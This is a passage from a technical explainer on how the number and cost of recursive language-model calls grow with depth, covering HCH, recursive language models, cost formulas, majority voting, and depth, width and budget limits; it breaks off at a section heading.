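# The exponential cost of deep recursive model calls, and how far caching and other workarounds reduce it

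## What recursive model calls are, and why HCH assumes deep ones

A recursive model call is a call that one language model call makes to another to get part of its question answered. The first call splits its question into smaller ones, the program starts a new call for each, and those calls may split their questions in turn. Engineers build such programs to handle inputs that are too long for one call, or problems with too many steps. HCH, a thought experiment in AI alignment (the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend), uses the same pattern and lets the splitting go to any depth. Each further level multiplies the number of calls, and working systems usually stop after one to three levels.

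### A small example

Multiplication shows the mechanism well, because nobody has to argue about how to split the question. The example comes from Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*; Ought is a nonprofit that studied how to break reasoning into small pieces. Its question is 351 × 5019, and one of the subquestions is 300 × 5019. The rest of the tree could look like this:

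```
351 × 5019              → 1,761,669
├── 300 × 5019          → 1,505,700
│   ├── 3 × 5000        → 15,000
│   └── 3 × 19          → 57
├── 50 × 5019           → 250,950
│   ├── 5 × 5000        → 25,000
│   └── 5 × 19          → 95
└── 1 × 5019            → 5,019
```

The root call receives 351 × 5019, splits 351 into 300, 50 and 1, and delegates the three resulting multiplications to separate calls. The call for 300 × 5019 receives only that question, not the larger problem. It sets aside two zeros and delegates 3 × 5000 and 3 × 19, which are easy enough for the calls below to answer directly. They return 15,000 and 57. The call above them adds these, puts the zeros back and returns 1,505,700. The 50 × 5019 call works the same way, while 1 × 5019 requires no further calls. The root then adds the three results to get the answer.

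The diagram is a *call tree*, with one node for each question. The seven calls below the root are *subcalls*, which are calls that another call made to answer a subquestion. The *branching factor*, written b, is the number of subcalls that a call makes. Here it is 3 at the root, 2 at two of the calls below it, and 0 at the calls that answered directly. *Depth* is the number of levels below the root, so this tree has depth 2 and a lone call has depth 0. Some papers count the root as level 1, so their depth 3 is depth 2 here. In many systems a node is a short series of calls, because the model works on its question over several turns.

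A procedure can use many calls on one question either in sequence or recursively. Ought writes f(x, n) for a procedure that solves a task x with at most n calls to a worker H, a person with 15 minutes. In the sequential version, each worker receives the partial answer of the one before. With three calls that is H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init"))), where the innermost worker goes first and the number is how many calls remain after that worker's. The recursive version is f(x, n) = H(x, H with limit n), where the worker may call further workers, who may call others, up to n calls across the whole tree. With no limit on n, the recursive formula becomes HCH.

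### HCH

HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", an acronym that contains itself. *Humans Consulting HCH* (Paul Christiano, 2018; first posted in January 2016) describes a hypothetical man named Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the machine.

Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*, on a site of mathematics and alignment explainers, builds up the tree in two steps. Suppose first that the machine imitates a woman working alone. When she consults it, she sits at the top of a tree of depth 1, because each answer comes from a copy of her with no help. Now suppose that the machine imitates her with access to that first machine. The tree has depth 2, and only the copies on the lowest level work unaided. Repeating this step any finite number of times still leaves a lowest level. HCH has no lowest level because every copy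 has the same machine as the original, which makes the tree infinitely deep. Rafael Harth, in the discussion under Christiano's post, described HCH as an infinitely large tree of humans with two settings, the choice of human and the time each one gets to think. He added that nobody could build it, because it would need infinitely many copies and each person's clock would have to stop while the subtree below worked.

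A tree of calls with no depth limit could easily produce nothing. Richard Kennaway pointed out in the same discussion that if Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, the imitation of Hugh does the same, and so on down. A commenter called Vaniver replied that the outcome depends on Hugh's policy. If he forwards every question unchanged, the result is "an infinite tower that never does any work". But if he answers whatever he can and splits only what is too complicated for him, each chain of subquestions should end in something easy, and the answers can come back up. In Vaniver's example, Hugh cannot prove a mathematical conjecture but could if he had lemmas A, B and C, so he asks for those, and the copy working on A asks for smaller lemmas.

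A second problem with chains that never end is that more than one machine can fit the definition. The commenter cousin_it gave the example of a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same answer. A machine that always returned this answer would be imitating its user correctly. Christiano agreed that HCH has no unique definition in such cases, and that somebody would need to rule out the bad solutions.

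So HCH can answer a given question with a finite tree, provided that Hugh splits the question sensibly. The definition sets no limit on the tree's depth because each person does little, and the less each one does, the more levels a hard question takes. Ought's *Factored Cognition* starts from the questions that someone with a computer can answer in 15 minutes. These include facts and simple calculations, but not a question about spontaneously broken supersymmetry if the person has never met that branch of physics. In a tree of such people, the one at the top would have to ask what a field theory is and what it means to break a symmetry. The people below would have to ask about whatever those answers rest on, until they reached questions a layman can answer in 15 minutes. Christiano was thinking of trees on this scale when he guessed, with a good deal of doubt, that ten levels of people with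 a day each might get from no calculus to general relativity.

Alignment researchers wanted a system like HCH because a person can train a model by judging its answers only as long as they are able to judge them. HCH might be far more capable than any one person, yet it consists entirely of steps taken by a person, each small enough to take with care. Christiano thought it was the best available way to define "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely. He also described versions that someone could build, such as a prediction algorithm that guesses what the human would say after consulting that same algorithm. The hope was that such a system would be as capable as the algorithm inside it and still reflect the human's judgment. He did not claim to know that it would do either, and he saw a tension between the two goals, since a more guarded human makes the system safer but less capable.

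Others doubted the premise. Kennaway suspected that Hugh would only get the answer he would have reached unaided, but faster. That may be true if Hugh has unlimited time, but the proposal concerns people with 15 minutes or a day, and it is an open question whether many short sittings can replace one long education. Harth likewise said that superhuman performance from HCH depends on a hypothesis about how far thinking can be broken up. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected on safety grounds. He argued that if a large aggregate of agents understands something that no single agent in it understands, the aggregate does not inherit its members' good intentions. He compared it to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, where a man who knows no Chinese follows rules that produce fluent Chinese. The room can order dinner, but the man cannot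 make the order reflect his own taste in food. Christiano answered that his argument was never that a system made of aligned parts must be aligned. Still, the worry seems to grow with depth, because any one person understands a smaller share of a deeper tree.

HCH comes in two forms. In weak HCH, people exchange plain text of bounded length. In strong HCH, a message may also contain pointers, which are short references to data or to other agents. A person can open a pointer or pass it on unread.

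The theory of both forms relies heavily on deep recursion. In *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020), Evan Hubinger assumed perfect imitation of a human who can do only quick computations, and proved that weak HCH can then settle any yes-or-no question that a computer could settle in time exponential in the question's length. The corresponding result for strong HCH covers every yes-or-no question that a computer can settle at all. In the proof for weak HCH, the human simulates the computer. To learn the machine's state after step i, she asks up to three subquestions about step i − 1. The tree therefore needs about one level per step, or about a million levels for a computation of a million steps.

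### A working relative: the recursive language model

Systems that people run are much shallower. One that follows the pattern closely is the recursive language model, which Alex Zhang introduced in a blog post in October 2025, according to Prime Intellect, an AI company that works on the method. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025, revised May 2026) describes it in full. Zhang and colleagues wanted to handle very long inputs, not to imitate a person's judgement. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and its answers get worse well before the window is full. Zhang and colleagues therefore store the prompt outside the model, as a variable in a Python session. The model writes code that inspects the variable, cuts it up and calls models on the pieces.

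The loop runs as follows.

1. The program starts a Python session, puts the whole prompt into a variable and adds a function for making subcalls.
2. It gives the root model a short description of that variable: its length, its first few characters and how to get at the rest.
3. The model writes a piece of code.
4. The session runs the code, which may search the prompt, slice it, send slices to other models and save their answers in new variables.
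5. The program adds the code to the model's history, along with the length of the printed output and a short extract from it. Everything else stays in the session.
6. If the code has set a variable named Final, the program returns its value as the answer. Otherwise it goes back to step 3.

Subcalls happen in step 4 as ordinary function calls in code, which allows a much larger branching factor. A model that had to write out each subquestion in words would run out of room after a few dozen, whereas a three-line loop can start a subcall for every line of the prompt, or for every pair of lines. Zhang and colleagues point out that the number of turns is limited. If each turn adds c tokens (the fragments of words in which models read and write) to a history with room for K, the root gets at most K/c turns, but each turn can launch as many subcalls as the code specifies.

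A depth setting limits how deeply subcalls can nest, though a run may well stay below the limit. At depth 0, the model has the Python session but no subcalls. At depth 1, the code can call a plain language model, which reads its piece of text and answers. At depth 2 or higher, the code can also start a complete recursive language model on a piece of the prompt, with its own session and subcalls. Once a run reaches the maximum depth, the function that starts a recursive model makes a plain call instead. Zhang and colleagues tried settings from 0 to 3 and used depth 1 as their default. Their benchmark results depended on the model and the task.

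One of their runs shows how small a call tree can be. The task came with 1,000 documents, totaling 8.3 million tokens, and asked for the winner of a beauty pageant at a town festival named after a vegetable stew. The clues were indirect and covered when the festival began, which months it takes place in, and what else happened at its thirteenth edition. The root model, GPT-5, first searched the documents for words such as "festival" and for the names of dishes it suspected. It found a promising passage and sent that document to a subcall, which found a likely name. Two more subcalls checked the year and the edition and reduced the winner's full name to a first and last name. The answer was correct. The tree had depth 1 and three subcalls, and the run cost $0.079. Nearly all of the 8.3 million tokens were only scanned by the text search and never passed to a model.

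Zhang and colleagues' design differs from HCH, most of all in what a call costs. HCH also puts the same person at every node, while their design used GPT-5 at the root and the cheaper GPT-5-mini below it. A variable that the model can pass along without reading works as a pointer, which makes the design closer to strong HCH than to weak HCH.

HCH ignores the time and compute that calls would take. Ought treats subcalls as returning instantly, because otherwise the whole tree would have to finish within the 15 minutes given to the person at the top. Ought also treats caching and lazy evaluation as out of scope when the question is only what amplified human thinking could achieve in theory. Vaniver remarked that HCH might prove the same lemma thousands of times in different branches, but this repetition isn't an objection to the idealized version.

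The number of subcalls matters a great deal to whoever pays for them. Zhang and colleagues ran their subcalls one after another, so each one added to both the running time and the bill. In another of their runs, a model named Qwen3-Coder had to compare how often two kinds of question occurred in a list of 3,182 questions. It wrote a function that made one subcall per line. The answer was correct, but the run cost $0.38, nearly five times as much as the search through 1,000 documents, even though the tree had a depth of only 1. Zhang and colleagues judged that far fewer subcalls would probably have been enough. They name "exploding sub-call costs" as a possible side effect of the method and leave the remedy to future work.

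## Estimating the cost of a call tree before running it

The size of a full call tree follows from its branching factor b and its depth d. If every call above the lowest level asks b subquestions, the tree has one call at the root, b on the level below it, b² on the next, and b^d on the last. The total is

N = 1 + b + b² + … + b^d

Multiplying both sides by b gives bN = b + b² + … + b^(d+1). Subtracting the first line from the second cancels everything except the two ends, so (b − 1)N = b^(d+1) − 1, and

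N = (b^(d+1) − 1) / (b − 1)

If b is 1 the formula fails, but the tree is then just a chain of d + 1 calls.

| Depth | b = 2 | b = 3 | b = 5 | b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 11 |
| 2 | 7 | 13 | 31 | 111 |
| 3 | 15 | 40 | 156 | 1,111 |
| 4 | 31 | 121 | 781 | 11,111 |
| 5 | 63 | 364 | 3,906 | 111,111 |
| 6 | 127 | 1,093 | 19,531 | 1,111,111 |

Each extra level multiplies the total number of calls by a little more than b. Most of the calls are on the lowest level, which has 625 of the 781 when b = 5 and the depth is 4.

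If b and d are a program's limits, N is an upper bound, and real trees often stay far below it. The multiplication example had at most three subquestions per call and a depth of 2, which allows 13 calls, but it needed only 8 because some questions were easy enough to answer directly. If each call in a tree with b = 5 has an even chance of answering directly, the average branching factor is 2.5, and a tree with a depth limit of 4 averages about 64 calls instead of 781.

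### From calls to money

As of December 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra. If a call reads 3,000 tokens and writes 1,000 on average, it costs 2.4 cents for input and 4 cents for output, or 6.4 cents in all. The table applies the same token counts to cheaper models.

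| Model | Cost per call | 781 calls (b = 5, depth 4) | 19,531 calls (b = 5, depth 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra | $0.064 | $50 | $1,250 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Sol | $0.016 | $12.50 | $312 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.0008 | $0.62 | $15.62 |
| Fable 5.2, with Haiku 5.5 on the lowest level | mixed | $10.48 | $262 |

The setup in the last row costs little because it sends four fifths of its calls to the cheap model. It only makes sense if that model can reliably answer the questions at the bottom of the tree.

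The token counts are the least reliable part of such an estimate, so measuring them on a few real calls from different levels is better than guessing. It is easy to overlook that the provider bills an answer twice, as output when the subcall writes it and as input when the call above reads it. It is also easy to overlook that a model working over several turns usually rereads its own history on every turn.

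Measured costs also vary a great deal between runs. On OOLONG, a benchmark whose questions depend on almost every line of a long list, Zhang and colleagues recorded an average of $1.10 per run with GPT-5 and a depth limit of 2, with a standard deviation of $3.25. With a limit of 3, the average was only $0.51. A depth limit alone doesn't predict the cost, because how much of the allowed tree gets used depends on the model. Across their experiments, the median run cost less than the median plain call to the same model, but the average run cost more, because a few runs in which the model struggled to find an answer were very expensive. The median cost is therefore a poor guide to the total for a thousand runs, and each run needs a spending limit that stops it.

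### Total cost and waiting time

Running calls in parallel shortens the wait without changing the bill, because the bill depends on the total number of calls and the wait depends on how many must run one after another. Suppose each call takes t seconds of its own work, including the time to combine the answers it gets back. A full tree takes (d + 1) × t if the program starts all the subquestions of a call together, and N × t if it runs them in turn. With b = 5 and t = 20 seconds, a tree of depth 4 takes 100 seconds in parallel and about 4 hours and 20 minutes sequentially. At depth 6, the times are 140 seconds and four and a half days.

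At depth 6, the lowest level has 15,625 calls, and few programs can start that many at once. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model coordinated hundreds of subagents in tests, and sometimes more than a thousand. If a program can run 1,000 calls at a time, the lowest level takes 16 rounds, the level above it takes 4, and the other five take one each. The whole tree then needs about 500 seconds, which is still far closer to the parallel time than to the sequential one.

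Slow calls matter more in a wide tree, since a call can't finish before its slowest subcall. If one call in a hundred is unusually slow, a tree with 625 calls on its lowest level has a 99.8% chance of at least one slow call there. Some subquestions can't run in parallel because the wording of the second depends on the answer to the first.

Zhang and colleagues ran their calls in sequence and warned that their running times depended heavily on that choice, as well as on the machine and the provider's response times. They expect that starting subcalls without waiting for earlier ones could shorten runs considerably. A run can take a long time even when it generates few tokens. In *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction of their work, DeepSeek v3.2 spent 741.5 seconds on one OOLONG question at depth 2 and generated just 11,715 tokens. It kept launching new calls to check answers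 it had already extracted.

Providers charge less for requests that can wait, but the waits add up across the levels of a call tree. Anthropic halves its token prices for requests sent in batches. OpenAI takes 40% off eligible background requests to GPT-6.2 Astra if the customer accepts an eight-hour completion window. In a tree of depth 4, four successive calls split the question, one answers it, and four more steps combine the results. If each of these nine steps is a separate request with its own eight-hour window, the bill falls from $50 to $30, but the answer may take three days.

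### Christiano's ten levels

Christiano's guess about general relativity was a reply to cousin_it, who had asked what HCH could do if each person could think for one day and ask 10 questions, with "10 levels in total". Christiano assumed that messages could contain pointers, and noted that most people were less optimistic.

"In total" suggests that the person at the top counts as the first level, which makes the depth 9. If every person asks all 10 questions and works for one day, the tree uses

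(10^10 − 1) / 9 = 1,111,111,111 person-days

or about 3 million person-years. With 250 working days in a year it is 4.4 million. If the ten levels are instead the ones below the top person, the depth is 10 and the total is ten times larger, about 30 million person-years. The wait is short by comparison. With everyone on a level working at the same time, the tree of depth 9 needs ten days, but on one of those days it needs a billion people.

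A student can get from no calculus to general relativity in perhaps five years. Splitting the work into days among a billion people would take some 600,000 times as much human time. Knowing that a system has ten levels is therefore not enough to judge whether it is affordable. Even at 6.4 cents a call, the tree would cost $71 million, and a call that replaced a person's day of thought would surely need more than 1,000 tokens of output.

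cousin_it raised the separate question of whether the tree would succeed, pointing out that one day is not enough to become fluent even in calculus, and asked Christiano to describe a typical day for people at different levels of the tree. The thread has no reply.

### How fast the subquestions shrink

Depth has so far been a free choice, but in many programs the task determines it, because the program keeps splitting questions until they are small enough to answer. The cost then depends mostly on how much smaller each subquestion is than the question it came from.

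Dividing up a long text is the harmless case. Roy, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Y-Combinator for LLMs*, built a version of the recursive language model in which the model no longer writes the code that controls the recursion. A fixed program cuts the text into b equal pieces, cuts those pieces again, and stops when a piece is at most τ tokens long. The model answers the question for each of these smallest pieces, and in most of the task types ordinary code merges the results. If T(n) is the cost for a text of n tokens and m is the cost of one merge, then

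T(n) = b × T(n/b) + m

and T(τ) is the cost of one model call on τ tokens. The depth is log_b(n/τ), rounded up. Raising b to that power gives back n/τ, so the exponential and the logarithm cancel and the number of calls is proportional to the length of the text.

With b = 2 and pieces of at most 10,000 tokens, the program halves a text of 1,280,000 tokens seven times, producing 128 pieces. It makes one model call per piece, plus one at the start in which the model picks the type of task from a menu, for a total of 129. Doubling the text to 2,560,000 tokens adds one level and raises the total to 257 calls. If the merges also needed a model, each tree would have almost twice as many calls.

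Rounding can spoil this when b is large. With b = 10, a text of 1,000,000 tokens divides into 100 pieces of 10,000, but a text of 1,010,000 tokens needs another level and divides into 1,000 pieces of about 1,000. The model reads hardly any more text, but it processes instructions and generates output for ten times as many calls. With b = 2, rounding can at most double the number of pieces. Roy and colleagues prove that b = 2 minimizes the total cost if the cost of a merge grows in proportion to b.

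A planner can compute all of this before the first piece goes to a model. The method was also 3.3 to 4.1 times faster than the ordinary recursive language model in tests on four tasks and nine models. Some of the savings come from using code for work that a model might otherwise do through subcalls. For questions about pairs of entries, the model labels each entry once and code compares the labels. A list of 1,000 entries has 499,500 pairs, so a program that made one subcall per pair would need 499,500 calls, while labeling the entries takes at most 1,000.

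Splitting a text is harmless only when each part goes to one subquestion, and it is easy to send a part to several by accident. If each call asks two separate questions about each half of its text, it makes four subcalls of half the size. After seven levels, the lowest level has 4^7 = 16,384 calls, compared with 128 when each half gets one question. The number of calls grows with the square of the text's length, which is still manageable for short texts.

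Search problems can be much worse. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, trained a small model to solve satisfiability puzzles, which ask whether some choice of true or false for each variable meets a list of conditions. A call receives the puzzle and the values chosen so far. If those values already settle the matter, it returns yes or no. Otherwise it fixes one more variable and makes a subcall, and if that branch fails it tries the opposite value. A subquestion has only one free variable fewer than its parent, so in the worst case, counting calls,

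T(n) = 2 × T(n − 1) + 1

with T(0) = 1, which gives 2^(n+1) − 1 calls for n variables. The next table compares this with halving a text of n pieces, where T(n) = 2 × T(n/2) + 1, T(1) = 1 and every merge is also a call.

| n | Calls when each subquestion is half the size | Calls when each subquestion is one step smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15 | 511 |
| 16 | 31 | 131,071 |
| 32 | 63 | 8,589,934,591 |

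Yang and colleagues trained only on puzzles with at most 15 variables. With 15 variables, the worst case is 65,535 calls, or about $4,200 at 6.4 cents each; with 30, it is $137 million. Real searches usually stop earlier, since a contradiction closes a whole branch and a solution ends the run. But in Yang and colleagues' experiments, the total number of tokens still grew rapidly with problem size, even though each call had a short context. On small Go boards, the longest context the recursive model needed was 54 tokens, compared with 16,356 for a model that wrote out its whole search in one sequence. A cost estimate based only on the size of each call would therefore be far too low.

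Hubinger's proof about weak HCH has the same recursive structure, but with up to three subquestions per step instead of two. For a 20-step computation, the full tree has (3^21 − 1)/2 calls, or about 5.2 billion. Most of these are repeats that storing answers would eliminate, but the basic procedure runs every one.

### The price of reliability

Ought noted that the probability of at least one failed call rises with the number of calls, so a system has to become more reliable as it becomes more capable. For tasks where every piece matters, Roy and colleagues give a lower bound on accuracy equal to the accuracy of one call raised to the power of the number of pieces, times a factor for errors in merging. With 128 pieces, calls that are right 99% of the time and perfect merging, the chance that all the calls are right is only 28%. The bound falls exponentially with the number of pieces, so it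 doesn't support their description of the worst case as a power law in the length of the text. When a single piece settles the answer, accuracy stays at that of one call.

The usual remedy is to ask each question several times and take the majority answer. The cost depends on what the repeated calls share.

Suppose that the program answers every question with k = 3 votes, and that each vote chooses and asks its own five subquestions. The root question takes 3 calls. These ask 15 subquestions, which take 45 calls, and every further level has 15 times as many calls as the one above. At depth 4 the total is

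3 × (1 + 15 + 15² + 15³ + 15⁴) = 3 × 54,241 = 162,723

Voting has raised the branching factor from 5 to 15, so its cost compounds with depth.

Now suppose the three votes on a question share one set of subquestions and read the same answers to them. The tree still has 781 questions, each with three calls, for a total of 3 × 781 = 2,343 calls. In this case, voting triples the number of calls at any depth.

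In a simple model of how the extra spending affects reliability, a call with correct subanswers goes wrong 1% of the time, independently of all other calls, and one wrong subanswer makes any vote that relies on it wrong. A question fails if most of its votes are wrong.

| Design (b = 5, depth 4) | Calls | Cost at $0.064 each | Chance that the final answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call per question | 781 | $50 | 0.04% |
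| 3 votes, shared subanswers | 2,343 | $150 | 79% |
| 5 votes, shared subanswers | 3,905 | $250 | 99.2% |
| 7 votes, shared subanswers | 5,467 | $350 | 99.97% |
| 3 votes, each with its own subquestions | 162,723 | $10,414 | 99.96% |

On these assumptions, taking more votes that share subanswers is much better than giving each vote its own subtree. Seven shared votes do as well as three separate ones with about a thirtieth of the compute.

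But with sharing, errors are no longer independent between votes on the same question. If one subanswer is wrong, every vote above it is based on the same mistake, and adding votes at that level doesn't help. The model in the table accounts for this, but not for a bad split. If the shared set of subquestions leaves out something essential, all seven votes are likely to miss it, whereas three votes with separate splits might not. So the case for separate subtrees is strongest near the root, where a bad split does the most damage. Using them only for the root question, with three shared votes everywhere below, takes 3 + 15 × 468 = 7,023 calls.

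Voting with shared results can make very long tasks reliable when each step is small. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a program that samples answers to a step until one of them leads by a set number of votes. According to the paper's calculations, practical margins are enough for a million steps even when the error rate on a single step approaches one in ten. To check this with a simple case, suppose the right answer comes up nine times in ten and there is only one possible wrong answer. With a required lead of eight votes, the wrong answer wins about once in 43 million steps, and a step takes ten votes on average. A million steps would then need about 10 million calls and would finish without an error 98% of the time.

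All of this requires the right answer to be more common than any particular wrong one. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that, as the number of independent samples grows, a majority vote between a right and a wrong answer settles on whichever the model gives more often. If a model gets a question right 40% of the time and otherwise gives the same wrong answer, a majority vote of three lowers its chance of being right to 35%, and adding more votes pushes it toward zero. It is worth testing the model on a few questions with known answers from each level of the tree before using voting throughout.

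## Setting limits on depth, width and total calls

A program can limit the depth of its call tree, the number of subquestions per call, the number of turns per call and the total cost of the tree. Only a budget for the whole tree caps the total cost directly, but the other limits are easier to set and stop some failures much sooner.

### Depth

The depth limit comes first because it is a single number and guarantees that the recursion ends. The program assigns each call a depth one greater than its parent's and blocks subcalls from any call at the limit. With a limit of 3, a chain can have at most four calls, including the root.

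A depth limit does not bound the number of calls. A Qwen3-Coder run with a depth of 1 made one subcall for each of 3,182 lines and cost $0.38. One subcall for every pair of lines would keep the depth at 1 but require 5,060,971 subcalls, which would cost about $600 at the same price per subcall.

A model at the depth limit usually has to answer directly. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, delegates work to *subagents*, which are subcalls with their own tools and context window. At the limit, it removes the tool that starts subagents, and Anthropic states that the subagent then does the work itself and returns one summary. The exception is a fork, a subagent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation. A fork keeps the tool but gets an error if it tries to use it. Keeping the tool makes its tool list match its parent's, so it can reuse the prompt the provider has already processed,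 which makes it cheaper. For other calls, removing the tool seems better, because an error uses up a turn and may arrive after the model has planned to delegate.

### Width

A width limit caps the number of subquestions that one call may ask. Combined with a depth limit, it bounds the size of the tree. For example, five subquestions per call and a depth of 3 allow 156 calls. The cap has to cover all of a call's turns together. If a program allows five subcalls per turn and ten turns per call, the branching factor can reach 50, and the same depth allows 127,551 calls.

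Many products instead limit how many subcalls run at once. OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, allows each agent five active children by default, so a sixth can start as soon as one finishes. Such a limit slows spending but doesn't cap it. If each subagent works for five minutes, a limit of 20 running subagents still allows 240 an hour.

A program can refuse a subcall over the limit and return an error. Telling the model the limit beforehand is usually better, because the model can then group its questions. With a width limit of 50, it could divide the 3,182 lines into 50 groups of at most 64. Comparing every pair of lines would need another method, such as Roy and colleagues' labels.

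When too many subagents are running, Claude Code refuses to start another and tells the model not to retry. Putting new subagents in a queue could cause a deadlock. If parents waiting for answers count as running, 20 of them can fill all 20 places, and none of their children can start. OpenClaw sets a separate limit on each parent's active children, so one part of the tree can't block another. The number of agents running at once can then grow with depth. With five active children per parent, a tree of depth 3 can have up to 155 agents running below the root.

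### Turns per call

Even with depth and width limits, a call can run indefinitely if the model keeps taking turns to work on its question. A turn limit ensures that the call finishes, as long as each turn also has a cap on output and a time limit for any code it runs. It also limits how much of its own history the call rereads. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens to the history, a call rereads 45,000 tokens over ten turns and 190,000 over twenty. A turn limit doesn't restrict how many subcalls each turn starts.

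A call that runs out of turns has often produced partial work worth keeping. Claude Code marks the output as partial, and the parent can resume the subagent. LibreChat's *Agents Endpoint Object Structure* describes a similar choice in that open-source chat application. Its `recursionLimit` setting, despite the name, limits the steps an agent takes in a run. At the limit, the application keeps the unfinished turn and offers the user "Keep going" or "Answer now". In an unattended call tree, the parent has to decide whether to continue or answer.

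Unfinished work is hard to hand over, as Ought found with an app called Relay. Each participant worked on a programming puzzle for ten minutes and left notes for the next. They made 281 attempts on 40 puzzles and solved four. Some participants couldn't have solved the puzzles alone, so the handovers didn't cause all the failures, but people did inherit bugs from earlier rounds. Ought thought it helped to spend part of a round preparing the next one. A program can encourage a model to do this by warning it a turn or two before the limit.

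Some programs return a failure instead. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Subagents* described a batch mode in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that starts one subagent per row of a spreadsheet, each with a default time limit of 1,800 seconds. If a subagent exits without reporting a result, Codex marks its row with an error, so the missing result is at least easy to see.

### A budget for the whole tree

A budget caps the total number of calls regardless of the tree's shape. The simplest version is a shared counter that drops by 1 with each new call. If the budget runs out, the order of work determines which questions don't get a call. Suppose every question splits into ten and the tree has three levels below the root, so a complete run needs 1,111 calls, but the budget is 1,000. If the program finishes each branch before starting the next, the root and the first nine branches use all 1,000 calls and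 the tenth branch gets none. If it works level by level, it starts every branch but has no calls left for 111 of the 1,000 questions on the lowest level.

The alternative is to divide the budget among the subquestions. Ought describes how Christiano did this in his implementation of ALBA, one of his alignment proposals. Each workspace, meaning the question, notes and subanswers that one person sees, has its own budget. A person who asks a subquestion sets the most that it may use. The answer comes back with the amount it did use, and the program deducts only that. In outline:

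```
solve(question, budget):            # budget is at least 1
    spent = 1                       # this call pays for itself
    for each subquestion:
        grant = a share of (budget − spent)
        if grant < 1: record "not asked" and continue
        answer, used = solve(subquestion, grant)
        spent = spent + used
    return combined answer, spent
```

A call with a budget of 100 uses 1 for itself and might grant 40 to its first subquestion. If the subquestion uses only 12, the call gets the other 28 back and has 87 left rather than 59. The refund arrives only when the subcall finishes, so a program that starts several subcalls together has to keep the sum of their grants within its remaining budget and can use the refunds only for later subcalls.

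Budgets of this kind guarantee that the recursion ends. Each call uses at least 1 unit and can pass on only the rest, so a budget of 1,000 falls to at most 999 at the next level and at most 998 at the one after. The whole tree, and therefore any chain within it, can contain at most 1,000 calls, because every call takes its unit from the same original budget. Without this minimum, the recursion might never end. If each call used none of its budget and passed half of it to another call, the budgets would run 1,000, 500, 250 and so on without reaching zero.

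Ought's *Patchwork*, a test program for HCH, has no budgets, so its developers wrote an explicit check for infinite loops. The program remembers what a person did in a given situation and repeats the action whenever the same situation comes up. Without the check, an action that leads back to the same situation could repeat forever with no human input. The developers noted that strictly decreasing budgets would make the check unnecessary, although a cache would then treat otherwise identical questions as different if their visible budgets differed.

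It makes sense to keep a depth limit even when there is a budget for total calls, because a run can use up its budget without doing anything useful. If every call forwards its question unchanged to another call, a budget of 1,000 allows 1,000 useless calls, whereas a depth limit of 3 stops the chain after four calls.

The exact cost of a call isn't known until it finishes, so a program with a budget in money can reserve the maximum before each call and refund the difference afterward. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, a call that reads 3,000 tokens and may write up to 4,000 needs a reserve of 18.4 cents. If it writes only 1,000, it costs 6.4 cents and the other 12 cents go back into the budget. A program that checks the total only after calls finish can overspend by up to $184 if 1,000 such calls are already running. The program should also hold back enough money for every open call to write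 an answer from whatever it has when the rest of the budget runs out.

### Splitting 1,000 calls

Dividing the 1,000 calls evenly across the same tree, with ten subquestions per call and three levels below the root, leaves 200 of the 1,000 lowest-level questions unasked. The root uses one call, and splitting the remaining 999 among its ten subquestions gives each 99, rounded down. Each of those uses one call and passes 9 to each of its own ten subquestions. Each call at the next level uses one and has 8 left for ten subquestions, so two are not asked. Rounding down also leaves 89 calls unused across the tree. Distributing them would reduce the number of unasked questions to 111.

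An uneven split of the budget can do much better than an even one if the questions differ in difficulty. Suppose four of the root's questions need only one call each, and the other six each split into ten, which each split into ten again. The whole tree now needs 671 calls, well within the budget, but an even split still gives the hard branches too few. The table shows both splits for both cases, without refunds.

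| Grants to the root's ten questions | True difficulty | Calls made | Lowest-level questions asked | Calls unspent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 each | All hard | 911 | 800 of 1,000 | 89 |
| 99 each | Four easy, six hard | 551 | 480 of 600 | 449 |
| 1 each to four, 165 each to six | The four are easy | 671 | 600 of 600 | 329 |
| 1 each to four, 165 each to six | All hard | 671 | 600 of 1,000 | 329 |

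In the last row, the guess is wrong, so the four calls with too small a budget each have to answer a hard question directly, and 400 lowest-level questions are never asked.

Refunds can make up for some bad splits if they arrive in time. If the root asks the four easy questions first, it gets back all but four of their calls and can give 165 to each of the others. If it asks them last, the hard branches have already run with 99 each. To avoid this in workspaces that stay open after answering, Ought suggested starting each subquestion with a small budget and increasing it later, which flags the workspace for another look. After the wrong guess, the root could use the 329 leftover calls to reopen the four questions with 82 each. That would reach another 280 lowest-level questions, for a total of 880.

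### What a missing answer looks like

A skipped call can be hard to notice in the final result. In the multiplication example from the first section, suppose the budget runs out before the call for 50 × 5019. If the root adds up the answers it has, it gets 1,510,719 instead of 1,761,669. The wrong total has the right number of digits, and nothing about it suggests that a part is missing. Similarly, a search that leaves 200 of 1,000 passages unread has a one-in-five chance of missing the only relevant passage, and a result of "nothing found" doesn't show that the search was incomplete.

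Error messages can also end up inside later questions. Patchwork lets a person include a subquestion's answer in another question before that answer exists. If the subquestion then fails, the next call might receive "What is 7 * [I can't answer that question]?" Ought considered preparing two versions of the next step, one for success and one for failure. The program would run the version more likely to be needed and go back if that guess was wrong.

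A simpler remedy is for every call to return a status of complete, partial or failed with its answer. Code can check the status before it uses the answer, and a parent that relies on a partial answer should mark its own as partial too. Calls can also report counts, such as "800 of 1,000 passages read", so that the reader can judge how much to trust a negative result. The program itself should record when a call had too little budget to split its question, because the model's direct answer may look ordinary.

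### Budgets with people

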